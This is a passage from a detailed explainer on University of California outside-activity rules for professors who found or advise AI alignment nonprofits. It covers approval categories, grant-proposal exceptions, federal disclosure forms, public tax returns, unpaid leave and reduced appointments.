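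An unpaid adviser is usually a consultant, since the university's definition of consulting includes free advice that furthers an outside organisation's interests. But an adviser with a title may hold an outside appointment instead. Lee told Santa Cruz faculty to request approval for any outside appointment, "even if previous advice said otherwise". The systemwide wording is narrower. It refers to appointments at a "research institute, or medical center affiliated with" another body, and it's unclear whether "affiliated" also applies to the institute. If it does, an independent laboratory might not count, though otherwise it would. At Santa Cruz, at least, an adviser with a letter of appointment probably needs approval, while someone who gives the same advice without a title only reports it. The University of California's *New Clarifications and Policy Revisions* says an outside appointment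 needs approval only when no agreement between the campus and the institution covers the activity.

Mentoring isn't on any of the lists, but a professor who mentors in a fellowship programme such as MATS may supervise a fellow's project for months. UCLA puts teaching at another institution in Category I if it is sustained, is paid or comes with an appointment. Lee also mentions teaching in a summer or special programme. A mentor who meets two fellows every week for three months therefore probably needs approval, with or without a stipend. A single call with a fellow is consulting at most. If the fellow joins a project in the professor's own university laboratory, there is a good argument that the supervision is ordinary university work.

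### Does "company" include a nonprofit?

Category I covers founding a "company", and an alignment nonprofit isn't a company in the everyday sense. Other parts of the list give some support to this literal reading. The item on research refers to a "trust, organization, government agency, foundation, or other entity", so the drafters could use broader wording when they wanted to. UCLA also distinguishes active founders from people who only receive equity in exchange for an investment, a distinction that only makes sense for a business. Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual*, which applies to employees of the national laboratory beside the Berkeley campus, is broader. It requires approval for any work in which an employee is responsible for running or overseeing "an organization or company", and for unpaid board service.

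However, the Category I list is open-ended, and it includes founders because of the amount of work they do. Finding the first staff and the first funder takes as long for a nonprofit as for a start-up, and possibly longer, because a nonprofit can't offer them shares. The broad reading fits the policy's purpose better, although a professor accused of breaking the rule would have a reasonable defence based on its wording.

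The question rarely affects whether a professor needs permission, because most founders also take a post that requires it. Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, but his position as chief executive alone puts him in Category I. The question does matter for a professor who spends a month setting up a nonprofit, hires a director and keeps only a seat on the board. On the literal reading, that professor reports the board seat and needs no permission. UCLA would also exclude someone who only signed the incorporation papers, since it requires "active and sustained involvement" from a founder. Professors whose cases are less clear can ask the department chair, and the 2020 policy requires them to disclose an activity to the chair if they are unsure whether it creates a conflict of commitment.

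### When advice becomes research

An adviser's role can move from Category II to Category I without anyone deciding to change it, because technical advice often leads to joint work. UCLA accepts that professors do research wherever the data and their colleagues are. But it classifies the research as Category I if the professor seeks to run a grant through another institution, holds an appointment there that is more than very brief or honorific, receives pay from it, or does the research under its auspices. Signs of the last are that the professor works in residence there and that the institution has a claim to the intellectual property or the credit.

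Suppose a professor comments on a nonprofit's draft papers once a month, which is consulting. In March the professor suggests an experiment, the nonprofit's engineers run it, and the professor co-authors the paper, listing only the university as an affiliation. That still looks like ordinary collaboration. By the summer the professor has a desk at the nonprofit, has signed over the rights to some code, and lists the nonprofit as a second affiliation on the next paper. This is now research for an outside organisation, and the professor should have had approval before it began.

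The exception for honorific appointments is probably out of date, since the policy now names honorary appointments. The revised policy also counts in-kind contributions, including office space, equipment and staff, as compensation if the giver expects something in return, such as the professor's time. An adviser who receives no money but has the help of two of the nonprofit's engineers may therefore count as paid. UCLA's test would then put the research in Category I, while at Santa Cruz pay doesn't affect the category. The two campuses' rules are easier to reconcile if pay is treated as evidence of whom the research is for.

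### When the nonprofit applies for grants

A separate rule on research funding applies to more people than the approval rule in APM-025. Under the University of California's *Requirement to Submit Proposals and to Receive Awards for Grants and Contracts* (1994), anyone who receives any part of their salary through the university, or uses any of its resources for the work, must submit funding proposals through the campus grants office. The award goes to The Regents, the university's governing body. This lets the university check projects for problems such as conflicts of interest and recover indirect costs, the part of a grant that pays for buildings and administration.

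This is awkward for a professor who founded a nonprofit, because the same philanthropies may fund both university laboratories and nonprofits. If the founder submits an idea through the university, the university employs the staff on its own salary scales, which the founder may have set up the nonprofit to avoid. If the nonprofit submits it, the founder may need an exception, which chancellors can grant only in unusual circumstances and when it is in the university's best interest.

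At UC San Diego, a professor who leads a nonprofit probably needs an exception even when the nonprofit applies in its own name. UC San Diego's *Exceptions to Conduct Research Outside the University FAQs* (2025) treats anyone included in a proposal, application or award as conducting research. The campus excuses people who are included only to describe their role at a company, provided that they do no work on the project, give it no support and take no salary from it. A founder who directs the research and draws a salary from the grant doesn't qualify. An unpaid chief executive who leaves the science to others has a better case, but would find it hard to deny giving the project any support. One could argue that no exception is necessary because the rule is about employees and "their proposals", and a chief executive who signs the application is acting for the nonprofit. Berkeley may interpret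 the rule differently from San Diego.

The conditions for an exception can be strict. Under Policy 909, UCLA (2022) forbids the outside project from overlapping with the professor's research at UCLA. Professors tend to found alignment nonprofits to work on questions they already study, so this condition could require them to split one research programme in two. They might keep the theory at the university and build the software at the nonprofit, for example, though each part would continue to depend on the other. UCLA may also require full-time employees to reduce their university effort while the grant lasts. It can't make exceptions for anyone on an H-1B, a common work visa for skilled foreigners, because their working conditions cannot change.

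The UCLA policy doesn't apply to fellowships that a funder publicly offers to award directly to faculty members. Affiliates of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private nonprofit through which many economists run their grants, still need an exception, but UCLA has a streamlined request form for them. This suggests that a university can come to accept a nonprofit handling its professors' research money. An alignment nonprofit with several professors from one campus could reasonably ask for a similar arrangement.

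The university has a financial reason to be reluctant. If a foundation would pay $2 million in research costs and another 15 per cent for overhead, the university loses $300,000 in overhead when the grant goes to the nonprofit. The founder's best answer is that the foundation would never have given the money to the university. UCLA requires applicants to explain why they can't submit the proposal through the university, and the founder can make that argument there.

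Dividing the grant between the two institutions may not solve the problem. The 1994 rule allows the university to be a subcontractor on a joint project, but the university must receive the funds for whatever part of the work its employees direct. If a professor directs the research at both institutions, then on a literal reading no research money is left for the nonprofit. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this, but it shows that the rule is a poor fit for someone who leads two research groups.

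A professor who gets an exception for the proposal still needs separate approval for the role. At UCLA, the vice chancellor for research decides on the proposal, and the professor then needs approval from the vice chancellor for academic personnel before starting the work. UC San Diego doesn't review requests retroactively, so a founder there can't wait until the grant is awarded to ask.

### Applying for approval

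The chancellor, who heads the campus, has the power to approve Category I activities, but campuses delegate this power differently. UCLA requires approval from the department chair, the dean and a vice chancellor. At UCSF, when a professor requests approval for an outside appointment, a committee under the vice provost considers any unresolved questions about conflicts, intellectual property and export controls, according to the campus's *Issuance of Revised APM-025* (2023).

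UC Davis' *UC OATS APM 025/671 Outside Professional Activities Guidance*, revised in July 2026, describes the application process in the most detail. The provost makes the final decision. Davis recommends applying at least eight weeks before the activity starts, so a professor who wants to open a nonprofit on 1 October should apply by early August. Santa Cruz asks for four weeks, or eight to twelve if the request involves leave. Founders often don't know that early whether their funding will arrive, but Davis accepts draft documents, so a professor can apply with an unsigned offer letter.

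At Davis, the professor first completes a review and consultation form, then attaches the result to a request in the university's online system. The professor must state their title at the organisation, whether the role is paid, and whether it involves management, a financial interest or foreign partners. They must also disclose any student involvement, which requires separate permission, and any overlap with their funded research or use of the university's intellectual property. Finally, they must explain how the role will avoid real or apparent interference with faculty duties and how it "enhances the mission of the University". The contribution to the university's mission is easy to explain if the nonprofit publishes its research and gives away its software, but overlap is harder to explain, especially if the nonprofit grew out of the professor's laboratory.

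A chief executive may find the box for estimated hours the hardest to fill in. Davis doesn't accept a figure above the annual limit and warns that a larger commitment may require leave without pay. Someone who works thirty hours a week for a nonprofit passes the academic-year limit of 312 hours in the eleventh week. An honest estimate would therefore force the professor to discuss leave or a smaller role before the work begins, which is probably the application's most useful effect.

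Approval generally lasts one fiscal year, though the systemwide policy allows up to five years and Davis allows up to three. Renewal requires less paperwork if nothing significant has changed. Davis treats some changes as significant, such as taking a new role at the organisation, moving from unpaid to paid work, or involving students for the first time. A founder who starts as an unpaid scientific lead and takes a salary when the first large grant arrives would have to update the consultation at renewal.

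### Refusal, sanctions and appeal

The 2022 draft does not list grounds for refusing a Category I request. It forbids any outside activity that creates a conflict of commitment, so a refusal would presumably rest on missed teaching, neglected students or too little time on campus. For a new nonprofit, the department would have to predict these problems, so it can only judge whether the professor's plan is believable.

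Campuses are more specific about grant proposals. In its current procedure, UC San Diego (2026) lists what the vice chancellor considers:

- whether there is a compelling reason for an exception;
- how far the outside work overlaps or conflicts with the professor's university research and duties;
- whether the professor can keep the two adequately separate;
- the risk of breaking another university policy.

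The department chair or dean has to approve the request before the vice chancellor considers it. Even a request that does well on all four points can fail, because the vice chancellor must also find that an exception is in the university's best interests.

Starting a Category I activity without approval is a violation even if it harms no student or colleague. Exceeding the time limits and describing an activity inaccurately are also violations, so a chief executive who understated their hours on the form would still be breaking the rules. The penalties are "discipline, corrective action, or administrative remedies" under the university's general policies on faculty conduct. The draft doesn't match specific penalties to offences, so the university would have to decide how differently to treat a professor who applied two weeks late and one who hid a second job for years.

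Professors who belong to the Academic Senate, the faculty's governing body, can file a grievance with its committee on privilege and tenure. Other academics have a separate grievance procedure. The draft mentions these rights in its section on non-compliance, so they clearly cover a professor whom the university has disciplined. It doesn't describe an appeal for someone whose request the university has refused. Such a professor could perhaps still file a grievance, but it is usually easier to apply again with fewer hours, or with a colleague as chief executive.

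### Leaving the judgement to departments

Some universities rely less on categories and central approval. The University of Chicago introduced a separate conflict-of-commitment policy for academic appointees and postdoctoral researchers on 1 January 2025, with an emphasis on management by each academic unit. At Columbia University, schools and departments also make most of the judgments, and the research compliance office helps when a case involves research.

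Unlike a provost reading a form, a chair knows who could take over a course if the founder had to spend October raising money. But the chair is also a colleague and may be unwilling to refuse a famous researcher who brings in students and grants. Two departments at the same university could also reach opposite decisions about the same role. For example, a founder in computer science, where start-ups are common, might be treated more favorably than one in philosophy.

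Under California's system, a professor must ask permission for the roles on its lists. The department chair usually sees the request first, but a senior official outside the department makes the final decision. This process is a sensible precaution for a chief executive's post but rather heavy for an honorary title. MIT bans full-time faculty from holding executive titles, so no one has to judge individual cases.

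### How often universities refuse

No public figures appear to exist on how often the University of California refuses Category I requests. The university should have the records to produce them, because professors apply through a single online system. UC San Diego keeps a list of all requests for exceptions to the rule on grant proposals, approved or not, and UCLA keeps copies of approved and denied forms. Neither campus has published totals along with its policy.

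A refusal rate would also be hard to interpret. Davis recommends that professors discuss outside work with their chair and document the conversation, and a professor who hears "not while you're running the graduate programme" may never apply. Others will reduce the hours or change the title until the request is acceptable. A 98 per cent approval rate could mean that a campus approves almost anything or that chairs had already talked people out of the doubtful requests. Counting the requests that professors changed or withdrew would help distinguish these explanations, but it would miss plans that professors dropped before applying.

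## What must be disclosed, and to whom

A professor who has permission to run a nonprofit must still report the work to the university and to others. Federal research funders have their own disclosure rules, conferences ask authors for affiliations, and the nonprofit files a public tax return.

| Audience | Main contents | When | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California | Outside roles and hours | Each autumn, for the year to 30 June | Chair, dean and their staff |
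| US federal funder | Titles, research support, time committed | With each proposal, then new support during the grant | Agency staff and the university's grants office |
| Readers of papers | Affiliations and funding | On publication | Anyone |
| The public | Nonprofit officers' hours and pay | Up to about two years after the work | Anyone |

### The annual report to the university

Professors at the University of California with appointments of 50 per cent or more report their Category I and II activities each year through the online tracking system. UCLA requires even those with no such activities to file a report certifying that they had none. A professor who leaves out a nonprofit post has therefore signed a false statement, which is harder to excuse than forgetting to file a form.

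Faculty may report their outside work long after they begin it. According to a University of California notice, UCLA faculty had until 30 September 2026 to certify their activities for 2025–26. UC Davis' *UC OATS Annual Certification Guidance* gives faculty until 13 November and deans until 16 December. A Davis professor who joined a nonprofit's board on 1 July 2025 needed no permission, so the dean might first learn of it more than 17 months later. The dean should already know if a professor is a nonprofit's chief executive, because that role needs approval in advance.

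Professors enter the hours they spent on each activity and state whether students took part. Starting with the 2025–26 report, Davis counts work on nights and weekends toward the time limit, a point the systemwide wording leaves unclear. At Davis, only faculty on the health sciences pay plan must also report their earnings. A chair may therefore know how many hours a statistician spends at a nonprofit but not the salary the nonprofit pays.

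Department staff can check a report for gaps before the chair and the dean review it. Davis won't finalise a report while a Category I request is undecided, so an executive post awaiting approval at least delays the report. But the staff, chair and dean have no independent record of the hours. A chair can notice missed classes but can't tell whether a professor who reported 300 hours at the nonprofit worked 600.

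### Office space, engineers and computing power

Since July 2024 the University of California has counted in-kind help, such as office space, equipment, and employees or students supported by an outside source, as compensation unless it is a true gift. Computing power isn't among the examples, but the list is open-ended and computing time has financial value. Suppose a nonprofit gives a professor's university laboratory 10,000 hours on its AI chips, worth $20,000 at $2 an hour. This is a gift if the nonprofit expects nothing in return, but compensation if it expects the laboratory to test its software or the professor to advise its staff. A professor who is the nonprofit's chief executive would find it difficult to call such help a gift, since the nonprofit already expects a great deal of their time.

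Engineers are harder to classify. Engineers who build the nonprofit's own software under the professor's direction are its staff, and their salaries don't benefit the professor personally. If they spend three months writing code for a paper from the professor's university group, they fit the university's description of employees supported by an outside source. Many alignment projects would fall between these cases because the nonprofit and the university group would use the same code. A sensible test is whether the university group would otherwise have had to pay someone to do the work.

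The university accepts reasonable estimates of value. UCSF also lets faculty state that they don't know the value, and its staff help price contributions from outside the United States. Computing time has a market price, though lending idle machines costs a nonprofit much less. The obvious estimate for engineers' time is their salary for the months they worked.

UCSF warns that its conflict-of-interest forms may miss in-kind support, such as computing power, because the federal health regulations behind the forms don't specifically list it as a significant financial interest. The campus planned to add questions about in-kind support from abroad to the tracking system. Computing power from a London nonprofit would therefore get closer attention than the same help from one in San Francisco. This difference comes from the policy's history and makes little sense as a way of finding conflicts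 of commitment.

### How concern about foreign influence widened the rules

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields, began enforcing their disclosure rules more strictly in 2018 because of concern about foreign influence. By July 2020 the University of California (2020) was telling researchers that "other support" included relevant unpaid positions as well as money. The university also audited its own exposure to foreign influence, and the February 2021 audit report recommended that the university consider requiring prior approval for all foreign activities.

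The University of California's *Systemwide Review of Proposed Revisions to Academic Personnel Manual (APM) Section 025* (October 2021) included a draft rule that would have required faculty to get approval for foreign activities in Category II as well as Category I. The draft would also have extended the rules on foreign activities to anyone with an appointment above zero per cent, and to ten more groups of academic staff, including postdoctoral researchers. A Berkeley professor would have needed permission to advise a London nonprofit for an hour, but could have given a San Francisco nonprofit the same advice and reported it later.

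All ten campus divisions of the Academic Senate commented on the draft. In *Proposed Revisions to APM 025 and 671*, Horwitz (2022), the Senate's chair, wrote that the Senate could not support it. He objected that the university had given no evidence of a widespread problem, that the paperwork would delay research, and that prior approval could compromise academic freedom. Professors might, for example, need permission to give expert testimony or present to the World Health Organization. Berkeley's committees asked whether a video call with someone abroad was a foreign activity, and how a professor could find out whether a company was foreign-owned.

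The objections about definitions were the most convincing, since professors can't follow a rule if they can't tell when it applies. The academic freedom argument was strong for testimony, because an administrator could block evidence that embarrassed the university or the state, but weaker for continuing posts, because professors in California already needed approval to direct an organisation.

The second draft, in September 2022, dropped the foreign categories and the postdocs. It also extended the approval rule to unrelated jobs, a change that was later dropped. Berkeley's committees complained that under this rule professors might need permission to referee children's soccer, teach yoga or keep bees. Cochran (2022), in *Second Systemwide Review of Proposed Revisions to APM 025 and 671*, reported for the Senate that the changes had not gone far enough. She also objected to the requirement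 to report in-kind help, partly because a gift as small as a pen might trigger it. The final policy kept this requirement. It exempts gifts, which addresses the example of the pen but not Cochran's stronger objection that valuing in-kind help takes time.

A Berkeley committee had proposed a much shorter rule, requiring faculty on federally funded projects only to comply with federal disclosure requirements. This would have met the audit's main concern with little new paperwork, but it would not have covered in-kind help to professors funded by philanthropies, as alignment researchers often are. The university adopted its own rules as well as the federal requirement, which applies regardless of appointment percentage. According to UC Santa Cruz's *APM 025* (2024), a letter to its academic staff, these disclosures go to the campus research office. A professor on a 40 per cent appointment therefore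 has no annual report to file, but must still tell a federal funder about a nonprofit post.

### What federal funders require

NSPM-33, a White House memorandum of January 2021, led to common disclosure forms for federal research agencies. NSF (2024) sets out what researchers must disclose and on which form. Two of the forms matter most for professors who also lead or advise a nonprofit.

The biographical sketch lists both paid and voluntary appointments, so an unpaid chief executive's post belongs on it. The statement of current and pending support covers all resources available for the person's research, even if they don't pass through the university. COGR, an association of research institutions, says in *NSPM-33 Implementation Guidance Disclosure Requirements* that the statement's purpose is to assess whether a researcher has the capacity to do the proposed work. The statement also helps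 funders spot overlapping projects and people who have promised too much of their time.

Professors must list consulting on the second form if it involves research, or if it relates to their research and could affect their funding, time or scientific integrity. They must also disclose any contract that requires them to hide their ties to the client, however short the engagement. This rule doesn't cover an ordinary agreement to keep a model's test results confidential, provided that the professor may reveal the relationship itself.

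Researchers report in-kind help worth $5,000 or more in a separate statement of facilities if they will use it on the proposed project, or under current and pending support if it supports other work and requires some of their time. At the price used above, 2,500 hours of computing time would reach the threshold. The NSF exempts gifts, travel to conferences, and mentoring that doesn't involve the mentor's own research. A professor who mentors a fellow on an unrelated project may therefore have nothing to disclose to the NSF, even though the University of California probably requires permission for the same work.

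During a grant, researchers report new support in their progress reports and must correct omissions from the original application. The NSF's list of what to disclose during a grant doesn't include appointments or consulting. Someone who becomes a nonprofit's unpaid chief executive halfway through a grant may therefore have nothing to report until the next proposal, unless the nonprofit also supports their research or the grant's terms require more.

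### Changes in 2025 and 2026

On 2 December 2025 the NSF gained the right to use analytical tools to check proposals and awards for missing disclosures, according to Kent State University's *NSF Most Recent Changes*. Such tools would easily find a professor's undisclosed nonprofit post if it were listed on a public website. Researchers must also certify that they have completed research security training, and the University of Utah adds that institutions must keep supporting documents for the senior people on a project.

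The NSF's basic guide still dates from 2024 because the agency deferred its planned 2026 edition and has issued supplements instead. In July 2026 it published a draft replacement, which was open for comment until 24 August. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the draft would expand the agency's power to remove a project's lead researcher or to suspend or end an award.

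The NIH switched to the common forms more recently. NIH (2025) announced them for applications due on or after 25 January 2026, but NIH (2026) extended a leniency period after researchers ran into technical problems. Harvard Medical School's *Biographical Sketch, Current & Pending (Other) Support, and NIH Biographical Sketch Supplement* gives 8 May 2026 as the date the forms became compulsory for applications and progress reports.

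A professor's tie to the nonprofit can change what they must list on the NIH form. The University of Washington's *NIH: FAQs on Reporting Other Support* exempts office space that a researcher has through a formal joint appointment, because the university considers it institutional support. Researchers must list other outside space related to their research, so a professor with only an informal affiliation would have to list a desk at the nonprofit if they use it for that research.

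### An example with a federal grant and a nonprofit salary

Federal agencies don't seem to set their own limits on outside work. UCSF's *January 2023 Issuance of Revisions to Academic Personnel Manual Section 025* (2023) gives the university's compliance office's view that NIH and other federal funders set no such limits, though some other funders might. But UCLA reminds faculty that the professional effort they disclose to most federal agencies may not exceed 100 per cent.

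A professor on a nine-month appointment might have an NSF grant and also be a nonprofit's paid research director. The grant would take one month of work in term and one in summer. The nonprofit would pay a salary of $80,000 for one day a week in term and two full months in summer. Funders count time in person-months, each equal to a month of full-time work. One day a week in term adds up to 39 days, or 1.8 person-months at about 21.7 weekdays a month.

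| Commitment | Term | Summer | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF grant | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Nonprofit post | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Teaching and other university work | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Total | 9.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 |

These commitments all fit, and the University of California's time limits allow them if the professor has approval for the post. If the professor then applies for a second NSF grant, the directorship goes on the biographical sketch. The first grant goes under current support, and the research at the nonprofit should too, with its 3.8 months.

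Whether the salary must be disclosed is less clear. The NSF exempts salary from the professor's home institution, which suggests that an outside salary for research counts as support. If the nonprofit paid the professor only to manage staff, the professor could argue for leaving the salary off the form, but not the title. A cautious professor would ask the grants office.

The nonprofit also lends one of its engineers to the professor's university laboratory for two months, at a cost of $30,000, and the professor supervises the work. The professor reports this help in the statement of facilities if it is for the new project, or under current and pending support if it is for a different one. *In the Shadow of NSPM33*, a presentation on the common forms, lists the required details: the source, dollar value, person-months per year, objectives and any potential overlap.

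If the new proposal needs two summer months, the professor will have promised five months of work in a three-month summer. The grants and the nonprofit together take only 7.8 months of the year, so an official looking at annual totals might see nothing wrong. The professor would have to give up the nonprofit's two summer months or move the new project's work into term, where it would compete with teaching. Completing the form honestly should reveal the problem, but only if the professor works out the months by season.

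### Canadian funders

Canada's federal research councils are also concerned about duplicate funding. The Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, a main source of money for Canadian computer scientists, requires Discovery Grant applicants to explain how their other research support relates to the proposal. A professor whose nonprofit pays for similar work would have to explain the difference.

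Canada's research security rules are narrower than the American ones. Since 2024, applicants whose projects would advance certain sensitive technologies, including some in AI, have had to attest that they have no affiliation with or support from foreign institutions that the government lists as security risks. These rules weren't written to cover posts at Montréal nonprofits, so the more relevant disclosures for someone in Bengio's position are those about overlap and those the Université de Montréal requires.

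### Affiliations and funding in papers

The main AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, review papers anonymously, so readers see the authors' affiliations only in the published version. Authors enter their recent employers in the submission system, which helps the organisers avoid assigning papers to the authors' colleagues. A professor who enters only the university could get a reviewer from their own nonprofit.

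NeurIPS also requires accepted papers to include a statement of funding and competing interests. The statement should include any computing a nonprofit paid for and any salary the professor receives from a nonprofit whose software the paper evaluates. The organisers have little means of checking the statement, but readers can see it and challenge any errors.

The affiliations listed on a paper are weak evidence of how a professor divides their time. Authors usually list the institutions where they did the work, but some list every post they hold. A professor who lists both a university and a nonprofit could spend two days a year at the nonprofit or run it. Acknowledgements can be more useful to a funder. If a professor thanks both the NSF and a nonprofit for computing power, an official can check whether the professor disclosed the nonprofit's help.

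### What the public can find out

Most larger US nonprofits, including Transluce, must file Form 990, a public annual tax return. It lists all officers and board members, even unpaid ones, with their average weekly hours and their pay from the organisation. It also lists certain senior or highly paid employees. A chief executive is therefore listed regardless of salary, but a research director may not be, and an adviser usually isn't.

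The return is due four and a half months after the organisation's financial year ends, and the organisation can get a six-month extension. If a nonprofit uses the calendar year, work done in January 2025 might not appear in a public return until mid-November 2026.

The hours are the organisation's own estimate, but they allow a rough comparison with university limits. In the most generous case, the University of California allows 104 weekdays a year, which at eight hours a day is 832 hours, or an average of 16 a week. A return that lists 40 hours a week would suggest leave, a reduced appointment, permission for extra days or a careless estimate, but it wouldn't be enough to show that the professor had broken a rule.

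Canada's public return for registered charities is less informative about individuals. It names the directors, but gives employees' pay only in bands, without names.

Faculty reports are harder to obtain. The University of California's *Annual Report on Compensated Outside Professional Activities* covers deans and certain full-time administrators, and the university doesn't appear to publish an equivalent for ordinary professors. But its records fall under the California Public Records Act, so anyone can request a professor's annual reports or the approval for a Category I post. The university must normally decide within ten days whether it has records it can release, though producing them can take much longer. It may withhold personnel records if releasing them would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy.

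How that exemption applies to a nonprofit post is debatable. A university would probably struggle to withhold a professor's public title or its decision to approve the post on privacy grounds, but it would have a stronger case for withholding a chair's comments on the professor's performance. Records requests can succeed. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica published a database of professors' outside income and conflicts of interest, using records from public universities.

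State public records laws generally don't apply to private universities such as Duke, Columbia and MIT, so outsiders usually have to rely on the nonprofit's tax return and whatever the professor chooses to publish.

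## Leave, reduced appointments and resignation

Running an organisation full time takes 260 weekdays a year, but a full-time professor at the University of California has at most 104 days for outside work unless the university approves more. A professor who needs another 156 will usually have to take unpaid leave, move to a smaller appointment or resign.

### Unpaid leave

Professors on approved leave without pay have no limit on their outside days, but they are still university employees. Those with appointments of 50 per cent or more must still get permission for Category I roles, such as chief executive, and file the annual report. These terms come from the 2022 draft of APM-025, and UC Santa Cruz repeats them in its October 2024 manual.

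A separate policy, the University of California's *Leaves of Absence/Other Leaves Without Pay* (2025), governs who can take the leave. It allows leave for "good cause", and its examples include service to a nonprofit, which benefits founders of alignment nonprofits. That example was added recently, in the same revision that added entrepreneurship. According to the university's *Issuance of Revisions to Academic Personnel Manual (APM) Section 759* (2022), a working group of its governing board wanted the policy to mention entrepreneurship explicitly.

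The university may approve leave for work at an outside organisation if the leave will improve what the professor contributes after returning. This condition is awkward for a founder because a chief executive's job, unlike a visiting post, has no known end date and lasts until the board finds someone else. A founder who plans to hand over to a successor after two years can make a good case, but one who hopes to run the organisation for a decade is in effect asking the university to keep a post open in case the nonprofit fails.

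UCSF (2024) tells its health sciences faculty that entrepreneurship leave is not a "trial" period for deciding whether to resign. This seems hard to enforce, since many people who take leave don't yet know whether they will return. UCSF also generally expects the leave to be for a company commercialising the university's own inventions, which would exclude most alignment nonprofits. The systemwide policy has no such requirement, and a campus could apply different terms to nonprofit service.

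A leave can last up to a year and generally ends on 30 June, so one that starts in January will usually last six months at first. The university can renew it for up to a year at a time, "but not indefinitely", and sets no maximum number of renewals. The University of Utah's *R6-314C* allows more than two continuous years only in exceptional circumstances.

Professors usually request leave and permission for the outside work at the same time. UCLA normally treats approval of the leave as compliance with the conflict-of-commitment policy, as long as the professor does what the request described. If a professor took leave to direct research at one nonprofit and then became chief executive of another, the approval would no longer count as compliance.

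Leave may also ease the problem with grant proposals. A professor on full unpaid leave who works only in the nonprofit's offices seems to receive no university salary and use no university resources, so could perhaps lead a grant there without an exception. But UCSF's policies on sponsored research still apply to its faculty on leave, so a founder should check with the grants office first.

Under the University of California draft, faculty must not attribute earlier work or income to their leave in a way that unfairly benefits themselves or a private company, or harms the university. For example, if a professor writes software in the university laboratory in May and goes on leave in July, reporting it as July work could give the nonprofit a false claim to it.

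### Paid sabbaticals and holidays

A professor on paid sabbatical has a salary and no classes, which leaves time to start an organisation. But the limit of 39 days (48 for faculty on twelve-month appointments) still applies, as do the requirements for permission and reporting. The draft applies these rules whatever the source of the salary, so they would hold even if a foundation reimbursed the university for the professor's pay.

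Applying the usual limit on outside days during a sabbatical is reasonable if one thinks of a sabbatical as paid time for research, since the university has released the professor from teaching but is still paying for the working week. Oddly, though, a professor with no classes gets no more outside days than a colleague who is teaching two courses. UCLA asks faculty to explain in the sabbatical proposal how the policy applies to any outside work they plan.

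A sabbatical can also come with an obligation to return to the university. UCSF's *Academic Leave Faculty* requires people who take paid academic leave to return for at least as long as they were away, or repay the salary they earned during the leave. A founder who spent a year on such a leave and then resigned to run the nonprofit would owe that year's salary.

Outside work done during approved vacation does not count toward the limit and requires neither permission nor a report. This helps only faculty on twelve-month appointments. Using four weeks of vacation this way would raise their total from 48 weekdays to 68, but leave them no holiday.

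### The costs of leave

The largest cost is usually the salary. A professor who earns $150,000 for the academic year gives up all of it and has to live on savings unless the nonprofit replaces it. Health insurance and pension contributions may change too. UCSF refers its faculty to a scheme that lets some employees buy retirement credit for time on unpaid leave.

For assistant professors, who don't yet have tenure, time may matter more than money. The University of California gives them up to eight years to earn tenure. At UC Santa Cruz, paid and unpaid leave both count towards the eight years, except for childbearing and parenting leave and any individual exceptions the university grants. UCSF says it will generally count entrepreneurship leave too. An assistant professor who spends two years on leave at a nonprofit therefore has at most six years at the university to build a case for tenure.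 Papers written at the nonprofit could strengthen that case, but internal tools and fundraising probably wouldn't.

Assistant professors also have less access to long leaves. Leave beyond one year is normally only for faculty with tenure, or the equivalent for teaching staff. For anyone else, the department must be certain it wants the person back, and even then it may not promise to keep them past their normal appointment term.

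At UCSF, faculty on leave must transfer supervision of their trainees and staff to a colleague for the whole leave, so a third-year doctoral student could finish under someone who knows little about the project. The trainees also may not join the outside work while they are students or employees of the university. UCLA is less strict and lets students take part in a professor's work during unpaid leave if the chair approves.

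Professors have to make arrangements for their grants before going on leave. UCSF doesn't typically let faculty administer grants while on unpaid leave, so the funder must agree either to postpone the project or to accept a new leader. Federal rules also generally require the funding agency's approval when a project's leader steps away for more than three months.

UCSF asks faculty to request leave six to twelve months ahead, which is a long wait for a new nonprofit. A founder who wins a first grant in March and wants to start full time in September has already missed the six-month mark by a few days. Until the leave begins, the founder can give the nonprofit only the days normally allowed for outside work.

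UCSF doesn't allow partial leave for this purpose. The professor can work part time for the company but must be completely absent from the university. Utah offers leave with partial pay for up to a year, which professors can use when an outside fellowship pays less than their salary. A founder in California who wants to keep teaching one course is better off with a reduced appointment.

### A half-time appointment

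A part-time professor with an appointment of at least 50 per cent gets the 39-day allowance for outside work, reduced in proportion to the appointment, provided that they are otherwise meeting their obligations. They may also do outside work in the time that the university isn't paying for.

A university employs a professor on a 50 per cent appointment for 97.5 of the academic year's 195 weekdays and lets them use 19.5 of those days for outside work. The other 97.5 days are the professor's own, so they have 117 days available for outside work during the academic year. If they take no summer salary, the summer adds 65 days, for a total of 182 of the year's 260 weekdays, or 70 per cent.

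In general, if *p* is the appointment as a fraction of full time, and *p* is at least one half, the number of weekdays open to outside work is

39*p* + 195(1 − *p*) + 65 = 260 − 156*p*.

| Appointment | Reduced allowance | Uncommitted days in term | Summer | Total | Share of 260 weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39 | 0 | 65 | 104 | 40% |
| 75% | 29.25 | 48.75 | 65 | 143 | 55% |
| 50% | 19.5 | 97.5 | 65 | 182 | 70% |

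A half-time professor who spends every available day on the nonprofit still gives the university 78 days, or two days a week in term. That is enough for one course, office hours and a small research group. The nonprofit gets three days a week in term and five in summer, which is more than the 130 days a half-time director needs but 78 days short of full time.

The professor on $150,000 would give up $75,000 a year for 78 more outside days, or about $960 a day. If the nonprofit pays at least that much, the professor is no worse off financially, apart from any loss of benefits. It is harder to reduce the university work in proportion to the salary. A department can halve the number of courses a professor teaches, but each doctoral student still needs about as much supervision as before. A professor with six students could easily end up doing most of the full-time job for half the salary.

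One semester of unpaid leave gives the same annual total as a year at half time, 182 days. The leave provides 97.5 weekdays (half of the academic year), the other semester's even share of the allowance adds 19.5, and the summer adds 65. But the days fall at different times. If the leave is in the autumn, the founder can work full time for 32.5 weeks in a row, from the start of summer to the end of the semester, and then has to drop to one day a week. A founder could use that period to hire the first staff and set up an office, but three days every week would be more useful for steady supervision of a research team.

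### Below 50 per cent

The University of California exempts professors with appointments below 50 per cent from its time limit, approval rule and annual report. Moving from 50 to 49 per cent removes all three requirements but reduces a professor's commitment by only two days in the academic year.

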